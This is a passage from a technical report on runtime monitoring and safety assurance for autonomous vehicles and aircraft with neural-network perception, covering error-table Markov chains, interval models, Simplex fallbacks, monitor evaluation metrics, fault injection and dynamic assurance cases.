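The transition probabilities for a learned component can come from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a network gives each answer for each true situation. Each count is divided by the total for its true situation. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) built a Markov chain this way, and *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applied the idea to a network that guides a taxiing aircraft.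 Engineers need labelled test data but no access to the network's internals, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) extends the table with checks on the network's answers. In the paper's example, a mobile robot stops at waypoints, and a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course with another robot. One check accepts an answer if the network's calibrated confidence is at least 80%. The percentages below come from the paper's 49,000 test samples.

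| True situation | Correct, confident | Correct, not confident | Wrong, confident | Wrong, not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | 41.0% | 49.6% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| No collision course | 57.9% | 19.8% | 2.9% | 19.5% |

Each row of the table adds up to 100%, apart from rounding, because the probabilities of all transitions out of a state must. The table follows the paper's general formula. The paper's worked example instead calculates the probabilities separately for confident and unconfident answers, so they add up to 200%.

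At each waypoint, the model assumes an 80% chance that another robot is nearby, and a 25% chance that a nearby robot is on a collision course. So 20% of the time there is a real danger, 60% of the time a harmless robot, and 20% of the time nothing. Suppose the robot moves if the network's answer is "clear" and otherwise waits and looks again. If m is the probability that the network misses a collision course and s the probability that it recognises a harmless robot as harmless, then

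probability of collision = 0.2·m / (0.2·m + 0.2 + 0.6·s)

The camera formula also applies here, with waiting in place of rejection. If the robot trusts every "clear" answer, m is 9.5% and s is 77.6%, so the probability of a collision is 2.8% and the robot looks 1.5 times on average. If it trusts only confident answers, m falls to 3.2% and s to 57.9%, which lowers the probability of a collision to 1.2% but raises the average number of looks to 1.8.

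Calinescu and colleagues automate this trade-off between safety and time. They vary the robot's probability of waiting after each kind of answer, use PRISM to analyse the resulting chains, and keep the best combinations that give at least a 90% chance of avoiding a collision. Adding a second check, for local robustness, brought the results closer to those with perfect perception. They prove that an additional check never worsens the best available trade-offs, because the controller can ignore it.

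All of this relies on a test set that represents actual operation. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) shows the effect of unrepresentative data on the same robot problem, using a network trained on data from a tiny part of the possible situations. The network missed 4.8% of collision courses in the original error table, but 92.3% when Fan and Lin measured the table again during operation. Putting the new values into the chain lowered the calculated probability of safe passage from 93.5% to 78.8%.

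Their chain counts some passes with no other robot nearby as collisions. The formula above doesn't, and it gives 98.7% and 79.1%, so the drop is larger than they report. In simulation, they also retrained the network whenever its recent accuracy was too low. In one test, this kept average safety at 90.5%, compared with 78.6% without retraining. A robot that guessed at random achieved 81.2% but took longer. A network in unfamiliar conditions can therefore be less safe than random guessing, and the original error table doesn't show this.

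### Errors that come in runs

Like the model of the fruit-picking robot, the camera formula gives every attempt the same chances. But if fog caused the first rejection, the next image is probably foggy too.

Suppose that 10% of readings are in fog, and that the averages over all weather are the same as before:

| | Clear air | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 97.5% | 72.5% | 95% |
| Rejected | 2% | 22% | 4% |
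| Wrong but accepted | 0.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Eventually acting on a wrong reading | 0.5% | 7.1% | 1.16% |

If the weather doesn't change between retries, the average risk is 1.16%, slightly higher than the 1.04% from the formula. But a monitor that uses the average would still report 1.04% in fog, where the risk is almost seven times as high.

The fog affects retries more. The braking car has a margin of 3.75 m and travels 1.5 m between readings, which are 0.1 s apart, so it has time for two retries. The chance of three rejections in a row is about 1 in 15,600 if the readings are independent, but about 1 in 930 with the fog. The same problem arises if the monitor averages two error rates according to the probability of fog, as in an earlier example, because the average is right for one reading but underestimates the chance of several errors in a row.

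Lighting greatly affected the accuracy of TaxiNet, Boeing's neural network for estimating a taxiing aircraft's heading from camera images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that it was correct on 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half the images were dark, a single error table covering both conditions would give an error rate of 27.4% and a probability of about 1 in 413,000 for ten errors in a row. If each run of ten images is instead either all bright or all dark, the probability is about 1 in 4,600.

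Watson and colleagues therefore build an error table and a Markov chain for each condition. To analyse a change from bright to dark, they calculate the probability of failure in the bright phase and the probability of each safe state it could end in. They use these as the starting point for the dark phase. They also derive rules that bound the probability of failure when the order of the conditions isn't known in advance.

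Separate tables remove the correlation caused by lighting, but only if engineers thought of lighting and the monitor can recognise the current condition. Within each condition, the chain still treats successive errors as independent. A camera that mistakes a particular poster for a truck will probably repeat the mistake in the next image, in any light. An engineer could add a state for "the last reading was wrong", with its own error rates, but estimating those rates would require labelled sequences of images.

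### Learning a chain with hidden states and intervals

Often the monitor can't observe the condition that matters, such as the true position of a vehicle or fog that lasts for many readings. A hidden Markov model represents this condition as the hidden state of a Markov chain and specifies the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses the observations so far to compute the probability of each hidden state, and then averages the risk over the states, weighted by these probabilities.

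In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn such models from simulated runs, but with an interval for each transition probability. Engineers supply the states and the possible transitions. Every interval starts very wide, for example 1–99%. Each new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the frequency observed in new data, as in the Bayesian updating described earlier. If the old bounds have a weight of 10 and a transition follows 10 of the next 100 visits to a state, the 1–99% interval shrinks to 9.2–18.1%. The method gives the old bounds less weight when new data contradict them, so the interval adjusts faster.

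One of their test cases is an aircraft that approaches a runway with vehicles on the ground. To see how the monitor computes risk, suppose a vehicle starts to cross the runway with a probability in the interval just calculated, and otherwise stays parked. The risk of a violation is 50% if the vehicle crosses and 2% if it doesn't. The aircraft's camera reports movement for 80% of crossing vehicles and 10% of parked ones, and it has just reported movement.

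| Probability that the vehicle starts to cross | Probability after the camera report | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% (lower end) | 45% | 23% |
| 10% (observed frequency) | 47% | 25% |
| 18.1% (upper end) | 64% | 33% |

The monitor reports the highest risk of any chain within the intervals, here 33%. With an alarm threshold of 30%, it raises an alarm, while a monitor that uses the single value of 10% doesn't. If the true probability of crossing is 15%, the risk is 30.1% and the alarm is correct.

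For longer sequences, the software makes a copy of the model for each observation and adds two final states, one for a violation and one for no violation. An algorithm then finds the highest probability of reaching the violation state, given the observations, without trying every chain. The calculation time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

### Refinement by conformance testing

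Random simulation provides a lot of data about common situations but little about rare ones, so the intervals for rare situations stay wide. Skurka and colleagues therefore test the monitor repeatedly while it learns. They generate sequences of observations and calculate the lowest and highest risk for each one (23% and 33% in the runway example). If the average difference between the two is above a chosen limit, the software simulates more runs that resemble the sequences with the widest ranges, updates the intervals and tests again.

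This "conformance testing" measures how uncertain the monitor is. It doesn't compare the predicted risk with the number of violations that actually occur, so a narrow range can still be wrong.

The method has two main guarantees. If the true transition probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor, which computes the risk from the true chain and the same observations. With unlimited data, the intervals converge to the true probabilities. Both guarantees require the model to have the right states, and neither establishes how much data is needed for the intervals to be reliable. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong about a particular run, because the observations may be misleading.

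Skurka and colleagues tested the method on simulated runway approaches, two robots that must avoid each other, and the board game Snakes and Ladders. They compared it with two monitors that learn a risk estimate from the data without a model, one using regression and the other a neural network with conformal prediction. All three had the same amount of training data.

In all but one case, excluding the largest models, the interval monitor missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold. It can do this because it overestimates the risk, yet its false-alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's. The two monitors that did not use a model were less accurate, but the comparison put conformal prediction at a disadvantage because that method was designed for systems without random behaviour.

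A hidden Markov model with single probabilities instead of intervals is a closer competitor. In one test with two robots, it underestimated the risk in almost half the sequences, usually by a small amount, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. On a model built to contain very rare situations, the single-value monitor sometimes rated a high risk as low because it had learned the probabilities from only a few examples.

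The exception was a version of Snakes and Ladders that hid some state variables from the learner. The interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk in that version, as can happen when the model lacks the right states. This result is the most relevant to learned perception, because engineers can't be sure they have included every condition that affects the errors. The other test systems are Markov models themselves, so they fit the method's assumptions better than a real aircraft would.

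Refinement helped to varying degrees. In one test with two robots, it produced an equally good monitor after exploring about a third fewer states, but it made little difference in a runway test with 1,170 states. With 10,760 states, every monitor was far from the ideal one, possibly because violations were so rare. With 21,520 states, the experiment exceeded its 12-hour limit.

Computing one risk estimate took 20 ms for a model with 2,161 states, compared with 1.8 ms for the single-value model and 0.003 ms for regression. The braking car would travel 0.3 m in 20 ms, which is acceptable, but a realistic traffic scene could need a much larger model.

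## Responding in time and measuring the protection

Calculation time matters because a correct alarm protects nobody unless the car has a safe response and starts it early enough.

### The time budget

The monitor has to detect a problem, diagnose it and switch to the response before the gap shrinks to the required gap:

detection + diagnosis + switching ≤ (gap − required gap) / v

For the braking car, this is 3.75/15 = 0.25 s, on top of the normal reaction delay, which the required gap already includes.

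Suppose the camera detector loses the obstacle at 30 m, so the planner doesn't brake, but the lidar still detects it. Readings arrive every 0.1 s, diagnosis takes 0.04 s and switching takes 0.05 s.

| Readings the monitor needs | Longest detection time | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.19 s | The car stops 0.9 m short |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 0.29 s | The car hits the obstacle at 2.7 m/s (10 km/h) |
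| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.59 s | The car hits the obstacle at 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) |

Waiting for a second reading would prevent many false alarms but would take slightly more time than the car has. Without the diagnosis, the total for two readings would be exactly 0.25 s.

With brakes at half strength, the budget is (30 − 45)/15 = −1 s, so even an instant alarm would come too late. The monitor has to detect weak brakes while the road ahead is still clear.

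### Diagnosing first or acting first

Diagnosis should come before the response if there is time for it and the safe response depends on which fault occurred. Suppose the obstacle is 40 m away and the lane to the left looks free. If the brakes are weak, the car can't stop in time and should probably change lanes. If the camera is faulty, the lane may not be free, and braking is safer.

The car should act before diagnosing the fault if diagnosis would use up the time available to respond and some mild action is safe whichever fault is present. For example, an obstacle is 60 m away, and a low deceleration reading could mean weak brakes or a faulty sensor. The monitor needs 1.5 s to tell which.

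| During the diagnosis, the car | Speed afterwards | Gap afterwards | Required gap if the brakes are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed | 15 m/s | 37.5 m | 45 m |
| slows down at 2 m/s² | 12 m/s | 39.75 m | 30 m |

If the car slows down, it can still stop in time even with weak brakes.

### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to organise a response is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha described in 2001 as "using simplicity to control complexity". An advanced controller, which may contain learned components, normally drives the system. A switching rule determines when to hand control to a simpler, verified fallback, which can keep the system safe but usually performs worse.

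The rule has to trigger while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the car's fallback is full braking and the required gap is 26.25 m. If the monitor checks the gap every 0.1 s and switching takes 0.05 s, the car can travel another 2.25 m before the fallback takes over, so the monitor has to switch when the gap is 28.5 m or less.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) standardizes this architecture for aircraft, mainly unmanned ones. It distinguishes the "predefined bound", which the system must never cross, from the "trigger threshold", an earlier limit at which the monitor acts. Crossing the predefined bound counts as a failure of the whole protective system, even if nothing bad happens.

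The standard protects only in situations where a monitor can detect the misbehaviour and a fallback can deal with it. If the car's monitor relies on a lidar with a range of 60 m, the car can't safely exceed 24 m/s (86 km/h), because at higher speeds it needs more than 60 m to stop. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers have to add monitors and fallbacks for the situations that aren't covered or forbid operation in them.

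Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped revise the standard, discuss other design problems. The monitor and fallback need the level of assurance that the advanced controller's task requires, so a weakly tested monitor can't protect a safety-critical function. If the system has several fallbacks, the monitor must select exactly one. The monitor may later return control to the advanced controller. If it uses the same threshold in both directions, it could switch back and forth rapidly. The car could avoid this by switching to the fallback at 28.5 m and back only at, say, 35 m.

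One aim of the standard is to let manufacturers update the advanced controller without repeating most of the certification. This is attractive for neural networks, which engineers retrain often. But it works only if the monitor and fallback are easier to verify than the network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists this as an open question.

### A taxiing aircraft

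Cofer's team applied the 2017 edition of F3269 to another taxiing aircraft that uses a neural network to locate the centreline in camera images. Collins Aerospace, which led the project, says the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform.

Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without the network:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time | Preferred |
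| Computer vision | Looks for the edges and pattern of the centreline | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |

A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. Another component predicts the aircraft's distance from the centreline and commands it to keep normal speed, slow down or halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps the aircraft resume after a temporary intervention.

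The "slow" command is an example of acting before the diagnosis is complete. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft is itself a hazard.

To provoke errors, the team trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, missed hazards or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can work but not how reliably.

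*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports figures from a similar simulation, in which an aircraft has to stay within 6 m of the centreline while conditions such as darkness gradually degrade its camera images. The fallback is to brake to a stop. More than 80% of the runs in which the monitor triggered the fallback would otherwise have ended in failure. The rate of incorrect triggering was close to zero for risk tolerances as low as 5%.

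Such results depend on the choice of limit. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement for its taxiing network was to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. This is a reasonable target for the network, but on a runway with 6 m on each side, a monitor that halted the aircraft at 1.5 m would often stop it needlessly.

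Ancel (2024) describes flight tests in which onboard software detected and assessed hazards, such as a risk of losing control, and commanded manoeuvres in response.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Monitors in a Simplex architecture traditionally ignore the outputs of learned components, which can make the monitors overcautious. A monitor that detects obstacles but not lanes, for example, may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) studies when a monitor can use learned outputs without losing its safety guarantee.

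One monitor detects obstacles in a car's lidar data with a geometric algorithm. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop for such an obstacle. The monitor takes the lane boundaries from a neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles beyond the adjacent lanes.

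Whether the monitor can use a learned output depends on how faults spread through the software:

| Relation of the output to the learned obstacle detector | May the monitor use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither depends on the other | Yes | A fault in the detector can't reach the monitor |
| The detector depends on the output | No | One fault could mislead both the detector and the monitor |
| The output depends on the detector | Excluded for now | It would create a loop that the analysis doesn't cover |

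Lane detection falls into the first row, so the guarantee covers an obstacle detector that fails while lane detection works. If both fail, the new monitor can be more dangerous than the older one, which doesn't use lane information. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident by itself 20% of the time, a detector fault causes one 50% of the time if nothing stops it, and a lane fault misleads the new monitor 40% of the time. With both faults, the probability of an accident is 20% with the older monitor, 36% with the new one and 60% with no monitor.

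"Neither depends on the other" means that neither uses information from the other, but their failures may still be statistically dependent. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, one end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so fog or a defect in a shared part of the network could plausibly affect both. Their guarantee also requires that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away.

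When a plan is unsafe, the monitor can also send the obstacle's location back to the planner and request a new plan, instead of overriding the unsafe one immediately. It accepts the new plan if it passes the safety check and otherwise brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in the CARLA simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario:

| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle near own lane: runs that completed the route |
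|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 10 |
| Older monitor, without lane information | 0 | 1 |
| New monitor, with lane information | 0 | 7 |

Both monitors prevented every collision, and using lane information avoided most of the unnecessary stops. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, no run completed the route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

The learned driver in CARLA couldn't accept instructions from the monitor, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, in another simulator. The car completed the route in 29 of 39 runs despite an undetected obstacle in its lane. They haven't tested the learned driver, the monitor and replanning together.

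### Monitoring the whole journey

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) examines planners that can avoid every collision but still fail the mission by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using too much fuel to reach the goal. A conventional Simplex monitor accepts commands that lead to these failures if they keep the vehicle safe.

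Before the car executes a command, the monitor predicts the command's effects several steps ahead. At each step, it checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to a possible collision and the distance to the edge of the road. It also checks whether the car can still visit the remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach the goal with the remaining fuel. If any check fails, the car falls back to following the lane and slowing down.

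Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands into a highway simulation and ran each monitor 108 times:

| What the monitor checks | Successful missions | Average number of fallback activations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0 |
| Vehicle safety only (Simplex) | 44% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules in the current situation | 44% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission, several steps ahead | 73% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current situation intervened often but usually too late. The full monitor cut the share of runs that violated a restricted area from 31% to 15% and took only 0.08 ms per step.

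The planner in this test followed fixed rules. In a smaller test, where a neural network issued the commands, the full monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%. With a monitor that checked only vehicle safety, the rate was 25%. Each figure comes from 36 runs.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 failed runs with the full monitor. The fallback activated in all of them but wasn't enough, and 24 involved a failure of vehicle safety. Detection was late or absent in only nine, so a better fallback would probably help more than a better detector. A strict Simplex design would also require proof that the fallback is safe, which Tsai and Hariri don't give.

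### Detection accuracy and actual benefit

Tsai and Hariri's results also show why detection accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor. They varied how many steps ahead the monitor looked:

| Steps ahead | Mission faults detected | Successful missions | Average number of fallback activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 16.8 |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 5.2 |
| 8 | 75% | 73% | 5.5 |

The monitor with the best detection rate had the worst success rate, because many of its alarms came too late to help. Tsai and Hariri prefer four steps as a compromise, but this setting rejected 8% of the feasible commands in a separate test without faults.

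Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April, use three measures that take the cost of false alarms into account. Each is a share of all cases:

- **Safety gain:** the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer.
- **Residual hazard:** the network is wrong but the monitor accepts its answer.
- **Availability cost:** the network is right but the monitor rejects its answer.

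The test used a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Three monitors were tested with it. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the permitted approach. The second checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges are within the usual range of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the network resemble those for correct detections. The table shows the results for 2,212 synthetic images. Its last column is calculated from the others.

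| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, and Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another. However, the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, and about three quarters of these rejections were false alarms. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have given a safety gain of 8.2%, so the monitors did only slightly better than chance. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the system used. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

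These measures count images, not accidents. One missed runway may do no harm if the next image is right, while the same error in every image for five seconds could be serious. A false alarm can also cause harm if the fallback is risky. If h is the probability of a dangerous error, m the share of these that the monitor misses, f its false-alarm rate and r the probability that the fallback causes harm, then

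probability of harm = h·m + [h·(1 − m) + (1 − h)·f]·r

If every missed error causes harm, and h = 1%, m = 10%, f = 5% and r = 1%, the probability of harm falls from 1% without a monitor to 0.16% with one. If the fallback is an emergency stop in dense traffic and r is 20%, the probability with the monitor rises to 1.27%, so the car would be safer without it.

### The monitor that rejects everything

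A monitor that rejects everything never misses an error, so its residual hazard is zero. With m = 0 and f = 1 in the formula, the probability of harm is r, the same as if the fallback were always in control. For a parked car r may be close to zero, but the car is then useless. An aircraft on approach can't stop, so rejecting every image is safe only if the aircraft has another way to land or can safely abort the approach.

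In their second experiment, Dario and colleagues added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the images, at three levels each. For five of the fifteen combinations, the monitor of image statistics had no residual hazard because it rejected every image. With medium defocus blur, the network was right on 58% of the rejected images. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice. This is reasonable if the fallback is good, but a residual hazard of zero doesn't measure how well the monitor distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

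Engineers can compare monitors more fairly by varying each monitor's threshold and plotting harm against availability. They can then compare two monitors at the same availability and check that each does better than random rejection.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a monitor catches every hazard in n independent trials. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

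| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that a monitor misses at most 1 in 10,000 hazards, engineers need about 30,000 trials without a miss. If one miss occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total. Each trial must contain a hazard, so if a car meets one every 1,000 km, 30,000 trials would take 30 million km of driving.

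Bansal and colleagues' experiment had no collisions in ten runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Their proof is stronger evidence, but it covers only cases that meet its assumptions.

Large numbers of images can also be misleading. Dario and colleagues' second experiment used 33,180 corrupted images but had far fewer independent trials, because the images were fifteen versions of the same 2,212 images, which showed only 79 runways.

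The trials must also represent actual operation. Bensalem and colleagues relate a network's error rate to a measure in the general safety standard IEC 61508, the "probability of failure on demand", or the probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. They recommend testing the whole system before analysing the learned component in detail, because testing the component alone can miss risks from its interaction with other parts. For a monitor, a whole-system trial should run until the fallback has succeeded or failed.

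### Fault injection

Real hazards are rare, so engineers often create them through fault injection, deliberately introducing faults and observing how the system responds. They can corrupt sensor data, change values in software or disturb hardware. Tsai and Hariri instead inject faulty commands. They specify each fault's type, severity, duration, the condition that activates it and the hazard it should cause. This makes a test repeatable and lets engineers compare several monitors under the same faults.

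But injected faults may not resemble real ones. Bansal and colleagues recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The driver therefore ignored the obstacle completely, while lane detection and the lidar were unaffected. In real fog, the detector might find the obstacle in one image and miss it in the next, and the fog could disturb the lidar too. A monitor that waits for two consecutive disagreements would catch the injected fault but might miss the real one.

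Dario and colleagues changed the images but not the aircraft's recorded position and angles, so the approach monitor could not detect the problem. A real fault in the aircraft's navigation system could instead make the position data wrong while leaving the images perfect.

The limit of 3/n applies only to the mixture of faults in the test. Suppose a monitor catches all 30,000 injected faults, but one in ten real hazards comes from a kind of fault that the test did not include. If the monitor misses half of those, its real miss rate is at least 5%, which is 500 times the test's limit of 0.01%.

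Engineers can reduce this problem by replaying sensor data from real failures and by excluding some kinds of fault from the data they use to tune the monitor. They can also use errors that a learned component makes on its own, as Cofer's team did with the badly trained network. Those errors came from real gaps in the training data, but a network trained without any afternoon data has a much more obvious defect than one that has passed its tests.

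## How the model supports the assurance case

Tests before release show how well a monitor performed under chosen conditions, but an assurance case must stay valid while the car is in use. A parametric model can help because it lets engineers write the safety argument in terms of the quantities the monitor checks.

### Four uses of the model

The model defines the terms of the safety claim. "The car can stop in time" is too vague to check, but the stopping-distance formula turns it into "the gap is at least v·τ + v²/(2a)". Engineers can measure every quantity in this inequality.

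The model also gives the cut sets, the combinations of faults that could violate the constraint, once fault variables are added. Suppose the braking car uses the middle of its three distance readings and drives more slowly when its estimate of the braking strength falls. The model has five possible faults. Each of the three sensors can overstate the gap, the brakes can weaken, and the estimator can fail to detect weak brakes. Software can check all 32 combinations and keep the minimal cut sets, in which every fault is necessary for the violation. The probabilities below assume that the faults are independent, with a 1% chance of a fault in each sensor, 0.1% in the brakes and 5% in the estimator.

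| Minimal cut set | Probability |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 0.01% |
| Camera and radar | 0.01% |
| Lidar and radar | 0.01% |
| Brakes and estimator | 0.005% |

A fault tree shows the same information graphically. The violation is at the top, an "or" gate connects it to the four combinations, and an "and" gate joins the two faults in each. The four combinations have a total probability of about 0.035%. In the safety argument, the list can serve as evidence that no single fault violates the constraint.

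The strength of this evidence depends on how complete the list of faults is. If fog makes both the camera and the lidar overstate the gap 0.1% of the time, fog is a cut set by itself, and the total rises to about 0.135%. An engineer who left fog out of the model would understate the total and make a false claim, even if the calculation was correct.

The model also helps engineers list the assumptions that need monitoring. These include the certified value of each parameter, such as a braking strength of at least 6 m/s², and everything the formula leaves out, such as slopes and obstacles that move towards the car.

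Finally, the model produces new evidence when a parameter changes. If the braking strength falls to 3 m/s², the car needs 45 m to stop from 15 m/s. Solving the formula for v shows that the car can still stop within the original 26.25 m at speeds up to 11.1 m/s (40 km/h). A new speed limit of 11 m/s would therefore restore the claim without changing the gap.

### A safety argument for the braking car

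The next table extends the Goal Structuring Notation fragment from the beginning of the report. The strategy S1 supports G1 through two smaller goals, G2 and G3, and the four assumptions apply to S1 and everything below it.

| Node | Content | Can a monitor refute it? | Can a monitor confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The car can stop before it reaches an obstacle ahead | Yes | No |
| Context of G1 | Dry roads, at up to 15 m/s | Yes, with a speedometer and a rain or friction sensor | Yes, with the same sensors |
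| Strategy S1 | Argument from the stopping-distance formula and its cut sets | Partly, through persistent residuals | No |
| Assumption A1 | The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² | Yes | Only while the car brakes hard |
| Assumption A2 | The reaction delay is at most 0.5 s | Yes | Only for each occasion when the car brakes |
| Assumption A3 | At most one distance sensor is wrong at a time | Yes, if all three disagree | No, because two can agree on a wrong value |
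| Assumption A4 | The model includes all credible faults | Only after an unforeseen fault | No |
| Goal G2 | The car keeps at least the required gap | Yes | For the present moment, if A1–A3 hold |
| Solution for G2 | Track-test report | No | No |
| Goal G3 | No single fault violates the constraint | Yes, through an incident with one fault | No |
| Solution for G3 | List of cut sets | No | No |

Most of the argument's claims cover all future driving, so a monitor can refute more of the argument than it can confirm. For example, good stops make A1 more credible, but no number of them can confirm it, and one weak stop disproves it.

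When A1 fails, the car needs a new argument with a lower speed in the context and a lower braking strength in A1. Software could in principle fill in both numbers.

### ENTRUST on an underwater vehicle

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method that automates updates to an assurance case. Engineers write the argument before release, leaving placeholders for evidence that depends on conditions during operation. When conditions change, the software chooses a new configuration, checks it against the requirements and puts the results into the placeholders.

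Their main example is an unmanned underwater vehicle with three sensors that measure the same property of the sea, such as salinity. The vehicle can switch each sensor on or off and change its speed. It has four requirements:

- It takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements per 10 m.
- Its sensors use at most 120 J per 10 m.
- Among the configurations that meet both limits, it uses the one with the lowest cost, a weighted combination of energy use and travel time.
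- If it hasn't found a suitable configuration within 2 s of a change in a sensor's rate, it stops.

At the start, sensors 2 and 3 are on, each takes 4 measurements per second, and the vehicle travels at 2.8 m/s. It covers 10 m in about 3.6 s and takes about 29 measurements, enough of which are accurate to meet the target. Then the rate of sensor 3 falls to 1 per second. The vehicle would now take only about 18 measurements per 10 m, so it would miss the target even if all were accurate.

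The software puts the new rate into a Markov model of the sensors and uses the model checker PRISM to test 147 configurations (21 speeds for each of the seven combinations of active sensors). It discards those that violate the accuracy or energy requirement and picks the one with the lowest cost from the rest, which has sensors 1 and 2 on and a speed of 3.2 m/s. Simple arithmetic gives about 28 measurements per 10 m for this configuration and an energy use of about 77 J, plus the energy for switching sensors. The vehicle switches sensor 1 on and sensor 3 off, then changes speed.

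The argument has one branch for the current configuration and another for the ability to change configuration safely. In the first branch, the new PRISM results become the evidence for the accuracy, energy and cost requirements. The evidence for the stopping requirement doesn't change, because engineers proved before release that the controller always selects zero speed if the analysis takes more than 2 s. The software stores each version of the argument so that auditors can see what justified the configuration at any given time.

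Calinescu and colleagues simulated 2,100 seconds of operation with several sensor failures and recoveries:

| Sensor condition | New configuration | Accurate measurements per 10 m without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 3 slows down | Sensors 1 and 2, 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| Sensor 2 slows down | Sensors 1 and 3, 3.1 m/s | 15 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 slow down | Sensor 1, 2.1 m/s | 7 |

Further experiments, 30 for each vehicle size from three to six sensors, used random energy costs and weights. The software found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. In a second case study, a currency-trading system also worked as intended.

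Reanalysis took less than 1.5 s for the three-sensor vehicle. An underwater vehicle can tolerate this delay because it can stop and wait, but the braking car would travel 22.5 m in 1.5 s. Analysis time also grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

The tests took place entirely in simulation, and the argument rests on the assumption that the vehicle and its requirements are correct. The vehicle has no learned component, and its software can measure a sensor's rate directly, which it could not do for a detector's error rate. Even in this setting, only a change in a sensor's rate triggers a new analysis. If a sensor kept its normal rate but began to give wrong values, neither the configuration nor the argument would change.

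### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A monitor often can't check an assumption about a learned component directly, so it may instead report a probability that the assumption holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose such a monitor in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for another underwater vehicle, which follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. One learned component detects obstacles in forward-sonar images, a second locates the pipeline in side-sonar images, and a third, a neural network, steers the vehicle.

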